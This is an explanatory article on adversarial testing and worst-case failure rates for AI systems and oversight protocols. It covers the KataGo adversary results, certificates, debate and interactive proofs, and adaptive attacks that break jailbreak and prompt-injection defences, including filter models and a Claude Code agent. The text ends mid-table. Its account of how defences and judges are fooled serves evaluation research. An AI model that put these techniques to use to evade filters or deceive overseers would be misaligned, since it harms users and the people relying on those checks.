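# Adversarial testing for estimating the worst-case behaviour of AI systems and oversight protocols

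## Why average performance does not show the worst case

Adversarial testing evaluates an AI system by having an adversary, which can be a person, program or model, try to make it fail. In ordinary evaluation, testers instead run the system on inputs like those it will receive in use and report the share it handles correctly. This share is an average, so it can be high even when the system's worst-case behaviour is very bad.

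An average weights each failure by how often its input turns up, so rare failures barely affect it. If a program fails on one input in a million, a test on ten thousand typical inputs will show no failure about 99% of the time, and the program is very reliable in ordinary use. But someone who knows the bad input can submit it every time and get a failure rate of 100%.

### Systems and oversight protocols

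Adversarial tests have two different targets, AI systems and oversight protocols. A system is a model together with the filters and other software around it. It fails when it does something its developers intended it never to do, for example, when a chatbot gives out dangerous instructions.

The other target is an oversight protocol, the set of rules by which a human or model judge, helped by AI systems, decides whether an AI output is acceptable. For example, one model might write code, a second model might list the bugs it can find, and an engineer might read the list and accept or reject the code. This protocol fails when the verdict is wrong, most importantly when the engineer accepts code that should have been rejected. The protocol does not fail when the first model writes bad code, however often, as long as the engineer rejects it.

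*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), an essay from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, gives a reason to think the worst case matters even without attackers. Many plans for making AI safe use helper models to train or check a main model. If training rewards the main model for winning the helper's approval, it also pushes the main model towards whatever fools the helper. The essay treats weaknesses in helpers as more worrying than weaknesses in the main model, because a helper's errors can shape the main model.

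### Three different failure rates

A developer can ask how often a system fails in ordinary use, under a list of known attacks, or against someone who is trying to break this particular system and can change tactics. People often treat these as the same question, but one failure rate can be low while another is very high.

Testing a system on typical inputs estimates how often it fails in ordinary use, and even a run with no failures limits how high that rate can plausibly be. For known attacks, testers replay recorded attempts and report the attack success rate, the share of attempts that cause the intended failure. But developers can train on these attempts, which improves the score whether or not the underlying weakness is gone. Estimating the worst case calls for an adaptive attack, one that its designer builds with knowledge of the defence it has to defeat.

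The game of Go has provided an unusually clean test of whether the three rates fall together as systems get better.

### KataGo

In Go, two players place stones on a grid to surround territory, and they capture enemy groups by enclosing them. KataGo, which David Wu released in 2019, is the strongest open-source Go program. It learned almost entirely by playing against itself. Its neural network proposes moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a search then looks ahead from the promising moves. The amount of search is measured in "visits", roughly the number of positions examined before each move.

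Researchers had good reasons to expect such a program to be hard to exploit. It ordinarily plays far above human level, an attacker has only a few hundred legal moves to choose from at a time, and it faces an opponent in every training game. An idealised form of self-play provably converges to a strategy that no opponent can exploit.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a second program solely to beat KataGo. Unlike in self-play, the adversary played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves, so it got better at exploiting that opponent without necessarily getting better at Go. When it searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict the replies. It started with random weights and trained against successively stronger versions of KataGo.

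The first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search. Its training used 0.13% as much computing power as KataGo's. It lured KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game when the scoring rules favoured the adversary. After the researchers added a hard-coded rule against premature passing, this adversary lost all 1,000 of its next games, so a developer who stopped there would have had a perfect score against the only known attack.

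Repeating the training against the patched program produced a different attack. The new adversary gets KataGo to build a large group of stones that loops back on itself, then captures the whole group. It won all 1,048 games when the patched program played without search, and 95.7% of games when it played at 4,096 visits, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than the best humans. Against the unpatched program at ten million visits, which takes over an hour per move on good consumer hardware, the adversary still won 72% of 50 games. For most of a typical lost game, KataGo's estimate of its winning chances stayed above 99%, often until one move before the capture.

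This adversary is a bad Go player that loses to human amateurs. It beats KataGo, which beats professionals, who beat amateurs, so no single scale of playing strength can represent the results. Wang and colleagues looked for this pattern because it distinguishes an adversary that exploits a flaw from one that is simply stronger. To their knowledge, nobody had exploited the flaw, although enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo for years.

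Wu gave his own account of the cause in a March 2026 interview with the Go teaching site Go Magic, *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI, and the Logic of Programming*. Whether a group of stones can survive depends on whether certain enclosed points count as real "eyes", and there is a rule of thumb for judging this from the neighbouring corner points. The rule works for ordinary groups but fails for groups that form a loop. Loops are rare in self-play, so the network fits the ordinary cases and extrapolates wrongly to the rare ones. Wu says nobody is entirely sure of this explanation.

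### Attempts to repair it

From December 2022, KataGo's developers started 0.08% of its training games from looped positions. The original adversary's win rate then dropped steadily, and it won none of 50 games against a May 2023 network using only 32 visits. Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further against the repaired networks, and it won 47% of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits with a slight variation on the same attack.

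*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean et al., 2024) examined this defence in later networks and tested two other defences. In the first, KataGo trained against the latest adversary and the adversary then trained against the latest KataGo, for nine rounds. The second replaced KataGo's network, which processes the board in local patches, with a vision transformer, which does not.

| Program under attack | Attack | Visits per move | Adversary's win rate | Source |
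|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo 2022, no defence | loop | 4,096 | 97.3% | Wang and colleagues |
| KataGo May 2023, trained on looped positions | loop, retrained | 4,096 | 47% | Wang and colleagues |
| KataGo December 2023, more such training | loop, retrained | 4,096 | 65% | Tseng and colleagues |
| KataGo December 2023 | "gift", a new kind | 512 | 91% | Tseng and colleagues |
| KataGo May 2024, training positions from both attacks above | loop, retrained | 65,536 | 56% | Tseng and colleagues |
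| KataGo after nine rounds of arms race | loop, final round's adversary | 65,536 | 42% | Tseng and colleagues |
| KataGo after nine rounds of arms race | loop, newly trained adversary | 512 | 81% | Tseng and colleagues |
| Vision transformer | loop, retrained | 65,536 | 78% | Tseng and colleagues |

The amount of search and the effort behind each attack vary between rows, so the rows do not form a trend line. The rise from 47% to 65%, for example, does not mean that KataGo got worse during 2023. The KataGo versions that had trained against the loop attack resisted the original adversary well but lost many games to a retrained or new one. The vision transformer learned only from games against itself. The original adversary won 2.5% of games against it at 512 visits, but a retrained version won 78% even at 65,536 visits. In the "gift" attack, which does not involve a loop, KataGo needlessly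 gives away two stones, and a rule against repeating positions then stops it from recovering.

The defences did help somewhat. The new adversary that won 81% of games against the arms-race version at 512 visits won only 4% at 4,096. Attacks also came to require more computing power, and in the arms race, finding new ones took 18 times as much as learning to resist them. Tseng and colleagues therefore suggest that training against a large enough collection of attacks might one day remove the vulnerability, though this remains a conjecture.

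As of 2026 KataGo's weakness is smaller but not fixed. Wu told Go Magic that KataGo now correctly judges the vast majority of positions it used to get wrong, thanks to many more hand-made examples, but that the fundamental problem is unsolved because there are too many rare configurations to cover. KataGo also moved to transformer networks in summer 2026. *Transformers are here*, from the analysis service AI Sensei, credits them with fewer misreadings of complicated fights, but this is evidence about ordinary use. The 2024 experiment gives some reason to doubt that a transformer alone removes the weakness, though it did not rule out that a much deeper one might. The most recent measured win rate for a newly trained adversary still seems to be the 56% against the May 2024 network, so current versions have been assessed by their developer but apparently not measured in this way.

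凤凰网's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026) reports that the Chinese Go champion Ke Jie said on a livestream in August 2026 that a human can now beat the top programs by deliberately playing messy, foolish-looking moves. This evidence is anecdotal, and the article gives no game records.

Matches against humans show that a system's worst-case strength can be far below its ordinary strength. In July 2026 the top-ranked player Shin Jin-seo beat KataGo by two games to one, playing for territory and avoiding fights, according to 서울신문's *AI 바둑神 꺾은 ‘인간승리’…신진서, 카타고 상대 극적인 역전승* (2026). He had a two-stone head start and five hours a game, while KataGo had 20 seconds a move (羊城晚报, *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！*, 2026). By contrast, a member of the 2022 research team, a Go expert but not a champion, learned the loop attack from the adversary's game records and won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo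 bot on a public server. He even won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start.

Go may be an unusual case, and the little evidence from elsewhere is mixed. *Probing and Enhancing the Robustness of GNN-based QEC Decoders with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studies a network that identifies errors in quantum computers. Extra training cut successful attacks on the network's weakest point by 96%, but a newly trained adversary then found another weak point. Accuracy on ordinary data had fallen only slightly, from about 96% to 94.5%. By contrast, *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) reports that a program for the bluffing game Liar's Poker became harder to exploit. Opponents trained to exploit an early version gained about 1 unit per game, while those trained against later versions gained only about 0.25. Self-play can therefore make a program harder to exploit, at least for that kind of opponent.

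### What an adversary consists of

Knowing that a system withstood an attack means little without knowing who attacked it and with what. A description of an adversary needs to include its goal, access, knowledge and budget, and how its success is scored.

In the KataGo experiments, the adversary's goal was to win by legal play, so it could only place stones or pass. It had gray-box access, meaning it could run KataGo's network on any position but could not read the network's weights. With black-box access it would have seen only KataGo's moves, and with white-box access it would have had the weights too. Even an attacker that can query a system freely may not know what defence is in place. The 2023 adversary did well because it trained against the repaired networks themselves.

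Changing one of these items can greatly change the result. The loop adversary, which had trained only against KataGo, won just 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other strong programs. Human players have since beaten both with the same strategy, so the low win rates were not good evidence that either program was safe.

The result should include the attacker's budget of computing power, time and number of attempts, because an attacker with an unlimited budget could beat KataGo by training a better Go program. The loop adversary used about 14% of KataGo's training compute. Whether the passing attack found a failure depends on what the testers had decided beforehand to count as one. The attack won under the computer rules that KataGo had trained on, but human players normally agree to remove hopeless stones before counting, and KataGo would have been ahead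 under that custom.

Humans, search programs and trained models can all act as the adversary. Humans bring understanding and can carry an idea from one target to another, as the nine-stone games show. A search program tests situations by a fixed procedure and keeps the damaging ones. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) presents one called MADRID, which needs no training of its own and does not depend on how the target is built. A trained model takes more preparation, but it can find strategies that nobody thought to write down. These adversaries can also build on each other's findings. In Go, a trained model found the loop attack, people learned it, and online players then discovered further looped positions that went into KataGo's training.

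### An opponent inside the procedure

Some oversight protocols include a permanent opponent. In debate, two AI systems argue against each other before a weaker judge, and each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes. The opposing debater attacks one answer at a time, whenever the protocol runs, whereas an adversary in a test attacks the protocol itself, for instance by looking for false claims that the judge will accept even after hearing the rebuttal. Debate still needs this second kind of attack because the model under training gains directly from fooling the judge. For that reason, *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* places debate in a family of methods that it subjectively rates as having a high risk of exploitation.

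## The worst case as a maximum over adversaries

The Go results are failure rates against particular attacks. A definition of the worst case also has to cover attacks that nobody has tried. Let P be a fixed system or oversight protocol, and let F(P, a) be the rate at which P fails when the adversary uses strategy a. The adversary set A contains every strategy open to the adversary, given its access, knowledge and budget. The worst-case failure rate is the highest rate that any of these strategies can cause:

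W(P) = max F(P, a), over all strategies a in A

In the KataGo experiments, F is the share of games that KataGo loses, and each strategy is a way of choosing legal moves. If A is infinite, there may be no worst strategy, because the failure rates can approach a limit that no strategy reaches. W(P) is then that limit, called the supremum.

*Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2018) defines a version of this for image classifiers, called the adversarial risk. It is the average loss over all test images when each image is given the most damaging change within a small distance of the original. This average of maxima fits the definition above if a strategy is a complete plan that assigns a change to every image.

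### What a search can bound

A search tries only some of the strategies in A, so the worst failure rate it finds is a lower bound on W(P), the worst-case failure rate. If one attack gets false claims past a judge 30% of the time, W(P) is at least 30%. The search gap is W(P) minus the worst rate found. It cannot be negative, but the search result alone is not enough to calculate it.

An unsuccessful search therefore gives no upper bound on the worst case. In an ordinary test, 300 typical inputs without a failure rule out a failure rate above 1% with about 95% confidence, because the test inputs come from the same distribution as the inputs in use. Failed attacks do not support the same inference, because they are not drawn from such a distribution and a single effective strategy among millions is enough to set the maximum. Uesato and colleagues explain that the loss on a test set is an unbiased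 estimate of the expected loss, but the loss against a particular adversary is a downward-biased estimate of the true adversarial risk.

Even the lower bound can be too high, because testers estimate F(P, a) from a limited number of trials. If 100 strategies each cause failure exactly 5% of the time and a tester tries each one 100 times, the highest measured rate will typically be about 11% by chance. Re-estimating that strategy's failure rate from fresh trials alone removes this upward bias.

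Uesato and colleagues call the search gap a model's "obscurity" to an adversary and showed that it can be very large. One defence for ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, kept 75% accuracy in the initial evaluation, but their stronger search reduced it to 0%. Many attacks on image classifiers follow the gradient, which shows how small changes to each pixel affect the output. Some defences made the gradient useless without removing the damaging images, so these attacks failed to find them. The stronger search did not need the gradient. Uesato and colleagues suggest asking whether a test would have detected damaging inputs if they existed, because this is often easier to answer than whether they exist.

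### A worked example

Suppose a company has to choose between two oversight protocols. Protocol 1 reaches the right verdict 99% of the time in ordinary use, and 96%, 94% and 40% of the time against three attack strategies. Protocol 2 manages 95% in ordinary use, and 90%, 88% and 85% against the same strategies. To keep things simple, suppose that nothing else is in the adversary set. The failure rates are:

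| | Ordinary use | Strategy 1 | Strategy 2 | Strategy 3 | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protocol 1 | 1% | 4% | 6% | 60% | 60% |
| Protocol 2 | 5% | 10% | 12% | 15% | 15% |

A red team that tries only strategies 1 and 2 will report worst rates of 6% for protocol 1 and 12% for protocol 2. The company then picks protocol 1, which also did better in ordinary use, and ends up with a worst-case failure rate of 60% instead of 15%. Both reported rates were correct lower bounds, but they ranked the protocols wrongly because the search gap was 54 percentage points for protocol 1 and only 3 for protocol 2. A comparison needs similar search gaps, and testing both protocols with the same attacks doesn't ensure that.

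The worst case is the right criterion here only if an adversary can choose strategy 3. If strategy 3 instead occurred by chance in fewer than about 8% of cases, and the rest were ordinary, protocol 1 would make fewer errors overall.

Uesato and colleagues found something similar when they tested two defences on small images. Under the original evaluations, a defence called PixelDefend kept 75% accuracy and adversarial training, which trains a model on attacks against it, kept 47%. The stronger search reduced PixelDefend's accuracy to below 10%, but for adversarial training it showed only that the true figure was below 47%. This removed the evidence for preferring PixelDefend. It did not strictly prove that adversarial training was better, since an even stronger search might lower that defence's accuracy too.

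### Choosing the adversary set

Adding a strategy to A can raise W(P) but never lower it, so a developer can get a better worst-case number by defining the adversary more narrowly. If A contains only published attacks, a low maximum doesn't show that P would withstand new ones. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) used adaptive attacks to break 12 defences, most of which were originally published with attack success rates near zero.

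Making A too large causes a different problem. Suppose an engineer checks a random 10% of an AI system's outputs and draws the sample only after the outputs are in. No real adversary could know in advance which outputs the engineer will check. If A includes an adversary that does know, that adversary never gets caught, and random checking seems worthless. A good checking scheme and a useless one would then both get a worst-case failure rate of 100%, so the measure couldn't help anyone choose between them.

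For image classifiers, Uesato and colleagues limit the adversary to changes small enough that the correct label stays the same. Without such a limit, the adversary could replace a picture of a cat with one of a dog and count the answer "dog" as a failure. Cryptographers instead limit the attacker's computation, and define security against every attacker within that limit. Nasr and colleagues want a generous limit for language models too, and argue that a defence that a cluster of graphics processors can break in 24 hours should not count as secure in the cryptographic sense.

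### Why the defender moves first

The definition holds P fixed while the adversary picks a strategy. A developer who wants the best worst case therefore has to solve

min max F(P, a), with the minimum over P and the maximum over a

In game theory this is a Stackelberg game, in which a leader commits to a course of action and a follower sees it before responding. Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues (2014) describe in *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* how Los Angeles airport used this model to schedule checkpoints and dog patrols, assuming that attackers would watch the patrols before acting. They note that a simultaneous game, in which neither side sees the other's choice, may fit better when security measures are hard to observe, as with undercover officers.

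The failure rate can depend heavily on whether the defender or the adversary commits first, because the other can respond to that choice. Suppose an engineer has time to check one of two files, and an adversary hides a flaw in one of them. If the engineer commits first, the adversary hides the flaw in the other file and always succeeds. If the adversary commits first, the engineer checks the file with the flaw and the adversary always fails. In general, the failure rate is at least as high when the defender commits first as when the adversary does.

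Randomness can close this gap. If the engineer commits to tossing a fair coin, the adversary can do no better than succeed half the time, even if it knows about the coin. John von Neumann's minimax theorem generalises this result. *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies* (Conitzer, 2016) explains that in a two-player game with finitely many options, where one side's gain is the other's loss, the best randomised strategy for a player who commits first is also the best when both players move simultaneously. The order of moves therefore seems to matter little in these games.

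For AI systems, it usually matters whether the developer or the adversary moves first. The minimax theorem applies only when the adversary sees the coin-tossing rule but not the result, and Conitzer stresses that committing to a mixture is different from randomly picking a commitment that the follower then sees. A developer who draws one of ten models at random and releases it has done the latter, since attackers can study the released model for as long as they like. Without randomisation, Jin, Netrapalli and Jordan (2019) point out in *What is Local Optimality in Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Optimization?*, the two orders generally give different values for the kind of functions that arise in machine learning, and there may be no pair of choices that both players would keep. They class adversarial training as a sequential game, in which one player picks a classifier and the other then picks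 the noise that damages it most.

A test on recorded attacks tends to underestimate the failure rate because the developer moves after the adversary instead of before.

Real attackers have aims of their own, and Korzhyk and colleagues note that deployed security games are not zero-sum. An adversarial test deliberately simplifies this by giving the adversary only one goal, to cause failure, which makes the game zero-sum. If anything, this overstates the danger from an attacker with the same abilities but different aims.

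### Completeness and soundness

For oversight protocols, the closest existing theory is that of interactive proofs, which computer scientists developed in the 1980s. A powerful but untrusted prover exchanges messages with a weaker, trusted verifier, who finally accepts or rejects a claim. The verifier plays the part of the judge. Hammond and Adam-Day (2024), in *Neural Interactive Proofs*, give the two standard requirements in a form that allows for small errors:

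- **Completeness:** if the claim is true, an honest prover gets the verifier to accept it with probability at least 1 − ε<sub>c</sub>.
- **Soundness:** if the claim is false, the verifier rejects it with probability at least 1 − ε<sub>s</sub>, whatever prover it faces.

The completeness and soundness errors must add up to less than 1. Both requirements are necessary because a verifier could be perfectly sound by rejecting everything, or perfectly complete by accepting everything.

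Completeness concerns one particular prover, so testers can check it by running that prover on true claims, but soundness concerns all provers. If each strategy a consists of a false claim and a way of arguing for it, and F(P, a) is the chance that the verifier accepts, then soundness means that W(P) is at most ε<sub>s</sub>. Because a red team tests only some of the provers, no number of failed attempts can show that a protocol is sound, although one success can show that it is unsound at the stated error.

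Anil, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games*, trained neural networks to play a small game about whether an image contains a blue plus sign. The prover always argues for "yes", and the networks learned a protocol in which the prover sends the verifier the coordinates of a patch to inspect. The right coordinates convince the verifier if there is a plus, but otherwise the prover can only send the coordinates of the most plus-like patch it can find, which the verifier rejects. A tester could establish soundness for a single image by trying every set of coordinates, but no such complete check is possible when the prover can write any argument in English.

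Interactive proofs also need the right order of moves. Anil and colleagues compared eight versions of their game, which differed in who chose a strategy first and when the players learned the problem. Only two versions guaranteed that the game's solutions were complete and sound protocols, and in both the verifier committed to a strategy first, before seeing the problem. When the prover had to commit first, it did best by sending nothing informative, because the verifier would use any information it revealed. When the players chose simultaneously, the stable outcomes included a sound protocol, but also one where the verifier ignored the prover.

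Hammond and Adam-Day showed that this guarantee depends on restrictive assumptions about the players' strategies. They then designed a game with several rounds of messages in which the valid proof systems are exactly the approximate solutions with the verifier as leader. The players' objectives depend on the worst case over all inputs, which nobody can compute for a realistic task, so the experiments had to sample it. One language model, the prover, argued about whether a program was correct, and a weaker one, the verifier, gave the verdict. For each program, Hammond and Adam-Day ran the trained models ten times and counted the programs on which the verifier was wrong every time. This measure is sensible but lenient, because a program that the verifier gets wrong 90% of the time still has about a 65% chance of receiving at least one correct verdict in ten runs and so not being counted. The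 measure also covers only the provers that training produced, whereas soundness covers all possible provers.

### Certificates

A certificate is a proof that no strategy in a stated set can cause more than a stated amount of failure. It gives an upper bound on W(P), and an attack gives a lower bound.

Randomised smoothing is a fairly simple way to get robustness certificates for large networks. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) build a new classifier from any image classifier f. The new classifier adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each pixel value in many copies of the image, runs f on each copy, and returns the most common answer.

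Suppose f classifies a share p of the noisy copies of an image x as "cat", where p is more than one half. An adversary shifts the image by δ, whose length ‖δ‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the pixel values. The certificate must establish how large ‖δ‖ can be before "cat" might lose its majority.

Only p is known about f, so the proof assumes the least favourable f consistent with p. This f returns "cat" on a region that contains a share p of the noisy copies around x, but as few as possible of the copies around the shifted image. The shift makes points in its direction more common and points on the opposite side rarer. The least favourable region therefore contains everything on the opposite side, up to a flat boundary perpendicular to the shift.

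Only the distance along the shift matters now, and in that direction the noise is a single bell curve. Let Φ(z) be the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z, and let Φ⁻¹ be the inverse function. For the region to contain a share p of the copies, its boundary must lie at a distance σΦ⁻¹(p) from x. The shift brings the centre of the noise closer to the boundary by ‖δ‖, so the share of "cat" answers falls to

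Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ)

This share stays above one half as long as ‖δ‖ is less than σΦ⁻¹(p), which is the certified radius. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p) is about 2.33 and the radius is about 1.16. A shift of length 1 leaves "cat" with at least 63% of the answers, while a shift of length 1.5 could cut it to 25%. A shift of length 1 is enough to change one pixel value from 0 to 255, or 1,000 pixel values by 8 each.

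Cohen and colleagues also proved that no larger radius is possible without knowing more about f. In practice, nobody knows p exactly, so one has to estimate a lower limit for it by sampling. Establishing with 99.9% confidence that p is at least 0.99 takes 688 noisy copies, even if f answers "cat" every time. The number of copies needed rises quickly with the radius, reaching about 100,000 for a radius of 4σ. Because the limit on p comes from sampling, the certificate is a proof that holds with high probability, not with certainty.

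With σ = 0.25, the smoothed classifier labelled 67% of ImageNet test images correctly, and 49% correctly with a certified radius of at least 0.5. If the adversary may make any shift shorter than 0.5, the worst-case failure rate on those images is between 33% and 51%, apart from sampling error. The lower figure is the failure rate without an attack, which is a lower bound because the adversary may leave the image unchanged. For a radius of 3.0, Cohen and colleagues needed σ = 1, and certified accuracy fell to 12% and ordinary accuracy to 44%.

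These guarantees apply to the smoothed classifier, not to f, and cover only changes of limited length. Rotating a photograph so slightly that a person would barely notice can still change so many pixel values that the rotated image falls outside the certified set.

### How far certificates reach for language models

The 2025 and 2026 certificates for language models cover far fewer inputs than a user can type. Some allow the adversary only limited edits to a prompt, and others analyse one prompt at a time.

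SmoothLLM, an early defence of this kind against jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training), changes random characters in several copies of a prompt and takes a majority vote. Its certificate assumes that an attack stops working completely once at least a certain number of its characters have changed. In *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025) tested this assumption on two 7-billion-parameter models and found it false. The attack success rate fell quickly as more characters changed, but their fitted curves for one model levelled off at about 1% or 4%, depending on how the defence changed the text.

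Kumarappan and Mehrotra replaced the assumption with a weaker one, that an altered attack still works at most a small fraction of the time, 5% in their example. With ten copies of the prompt, this gives a 95% chance of stopping an attack. They also assume that the attacker cannot adapt to the random changes as they happen. The 5% comes from measurements of known attacks, so a more resilient attack could invalidate the certificate. Their upper bound therefore still depends on how well the search found strong attacks, and a certificate is supposed to remove that dependence.

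Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, consider adversaries who can change only a limited number of tokens, or word pieces. Their defense randomly deletes parts of the prompt and combines the model's answers to the resulting versions. With Llama-3, this cut the success rate of gradient-based attacks from 84.2% to 1.2%. That drop was measured against particular attacks. The defense's certificate covers every variant within the permitted number of changes, but it doesn't cover an adversary who rewrites the whole request.

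*BEAVER* takes a single prompt and bounds the probability that the model's reply is acceptable. A language model gives a probability to each possible next token, so its possible replies form a tree. Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *BEAVER*, explore the likeliest branches first and use a fixed program to check each finished reply. If acceptable replies with a total probability of 70% and unacceptable ones with 12% have turned up so far, the true probability of an acceptable reply must lie between 70% and 88%. (A related method by Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, gives only a lower bound on the probability of harm.)

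Wadhwa and colleagues applied this to five models with 4 to 70 billion parameters. They certified a prompt as safe if at least 90% of the probability went to acceptable replies, and as risky if less than 90% did. When Llama-3.3-70B completed computer code, they certified 155 of 300 prompts as risky and 25 as safe, and 120 remained undecided. On a test for toxic language, they certified 54 prompts as risky and 142 as safe for the much smaller Qwen3-4B. "Safe" is a modest standard, since up to one reply in ten may be unacceptable and an attacker can ask again.

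The replies were also limited to 16 or 32 tokens, because the tree grows too fast for longer ones. The bounds apply only to the checking program's definition of an acceptable reply, and only to one setting of the model's randomness. Most importantly for the worst case, each calculation bounds F(P, a) for only one strategy a, which is a single prompt. Wadhwa and colleagues extended the method to a large bank of adversarial prompts by sampling from it. For every model, they found with 95% confidence that at least 42% of the prompts designed to extract private email addresses were risky. That percentage covers only prompts in the bank, so it puts no limit on what a prompt outside it could do.

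## Searching for failures in a fixed system

Certificates cover so few of the inputs a language model can receive that testers mostly have to search for failures instead. They hold the system fixed and keep trying inputs. Most of these searches follow a loop, which Nasr and colleagues describe roughly as follows:

1. Propose some candidate inputs.
2. Run the system on each one and score how close it came to the failure sought.
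3. Select the most promising candidates.
4. Use them to update the way of proposing, and start again.

Scoring is often the hardest step. If the score records only success or failure, every failed attempt scores the same, and until one succeeds the search amounts to random guessing. A finer score ranks the failed attempts, but the adversary can then raise its score without causing the failure. In one of Nasr and colleagues' experiments, the adversary learned to repeat a phrase many times, because language models tend to echo repeated text. This earned a high score but revealed almost nothing about the defence. The researchers therefore checked their successful attacks by hand.

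### Four ways to search

The main kinds of search differ in how they propose candidates and how much access to the system they need. Black-box access to a language model can mean seeing only its replies, or also the probabilities it gave to each token.

| Search | Access needed | Source of new candidates | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Weights | A calculation of which token changes should raise the score | Unreliable for text |
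| Reinforcement learning | Replies, often with token probabilities | A language model that trains on its own successes | Tends to exploit the score |
| Evolutionary | Replies | A language model that rewrites earlier attempts | Results vary between runs |
| Human | Replies | People's ideas | Slow, expensive and uneven in skill |

Gradients work well on images because a pixel can change slightly. Tokens are discrete, so a search over text calculates a gradient as if they were continuous and then swaps in the nearest real tokens. The gradient is therefore a poor guide to what the new text will do. One standard version takes 500 steps of 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries, to optimise a 20-token ending.

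In Nasr and colleagues' reinforcement-learning search, the attacking model made five attempts per session and received the target's reply and a score after each. It completed 32 sessions for each task, and training then adjusted its weights to favour what had scored well. Their evolutionary search did not change the attacking model's weights. It kept a varied pool of earlier attempts and prompted the attacking model to improve on some of them, with the target's replies included in the prompt. A second model rated each new attempt from 1 to 10.

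### Why the attack has to fit the defence

Other defences resembled those that Uesato and colleagues broke by searching without the gradient. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine image-classifier defences accepted at that year's ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. All nine were supposed to withstand attackers who had the weights, though none came with a certificate. Seven relied on hiding the gradient.

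The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes three ways this can happen. A defence may include a step that has no usable gradient, such as rounding. It may add randomness, so that the gradient's direction changes each time. Or it may process the image so many times that the gradient shrinks to almost nothing or grows out of control. Each problem calls for a different remedy. For example, an attacker can average the gradient over many runs of a random defence, or replace the rounding step with a smooth approximation when calculating the gradient. A generic attack includes neither remedy, so the attacker has to study how the defence works and adapt the attack to it.

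One warning sign of a hidden gradient is that black-box attacks succeed where white-box attacks fail, since an attacker with the weights can do everything that an attacker without them can. *Defense Through Diverse Directions* (2020) treats this as a strong indication. Researchers came to treat a checklist of five such signs as a sufficient test, but Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) showed in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that it misses some cases.

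In 2020 Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein combined several different attacks that need no manual tuning into a standard suite, and the benchmark RobustBench began comparing defences by the same standard. These tools make it harder to publish a good result by choosing a weak attack. However, a new defence may happen to disrupt every attack in the suite.

Nasr and colleagues argue that tests of defences got worse when researchers turned to language models. Most replayed a fixed set of old attacks or ran a generic search with little compute. Human experts also became more important, because they often break language model defences that algorithms have failed to break. For images, simple algorithms break defences far more reliably than people do.

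Tests that use known techniques remain common. The benchmarking company Artificial Analysis launched an index in December 2026 that includes a test of whether models' refusals hold up under common adversarial techniques (*Toward a safer future*, 2026). A model can do well on such a test and still be easy for an expert to break.

*The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) describes tests of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. (An agent is a model that acts through tools, such as an email account or a command line.) An outside firm commissioned by Anthropic ran 72 attack scenarios ten times each against the agent's automatic mode and reported a success rate of 0.00%. The security researcher Johann Rehberger then designed an attack specifically for this target, and it worked roughly 60 to 80% of the time. Heaton's account is second-hand and Rehberger's sample was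 small, so the exact rate is uncertain, but even a few successes show that the worst-case success rate was not close to zero.

### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

Nasr and colleagues' October 2025 study is the fullest demonstration of this problem for language models. They tested two of their 12 defences against jailbreaks and ten against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email, web page or other content that the model reads while working for someone else. The defences were of four kinds:

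- Three changed the prompt, for example by marking which text to trust or repeating the user's request at the end.
- Three trained the model on examples of attacks.
- Four added a separate filter model to detect attacks.
- Two relied on something the attacker was not supposed to know. One of these, MELON, runs the agent a second time with a different, hidden task and raises an alarm if it takes the same actions, since the user's request can't then be the reason for them.

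Most of these defences had published attack success rates near zero. Nasr and colleagues attacked each one with the searches they thought most likely to work. They used gradient search against only one, the prompt-based defence RPO, where it succeeded 96% of the time and reinforcement learning succeeded 98% of the time. Reinforcement learning also succeeded in every case they tried against two of the training-based defences, Circuit Breakers and StruQ. The attack success rate against the third, MetaSecAlign, rose from 2% with fixed attacks to 96% with the evolutionary search. Against Data Sentinel, the other secret-based defence, the adversary got the model to do a different task from the one assigned. The model did that task with over 80% accuracy, about as well as with no defence.

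They tested the remaining defences on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office and travel tasks for agents. In the table, "fixed" is the success rate of AgentDojo's standard attack, and "adaptive" is the share of tasks on which the evolutionary search found a working attack within 800 queries. The last column gives the share of ordinary tasks that the defended Gemini agent completed.

| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed | Gemini 2.5 Pro, adaptive | GPT-5 Mini, fixed | GPT-5 Mini, adaptive | Ordinary tasks completed (Gemini) |
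|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% | 74% |
| Spotlighting (prompt) | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% | 75% |
| Prompt Sandwiching (prompt) | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% | 73% |
| Protect AI (filter) | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% | 39% |
| PIGuard (filter) | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% | 39% |
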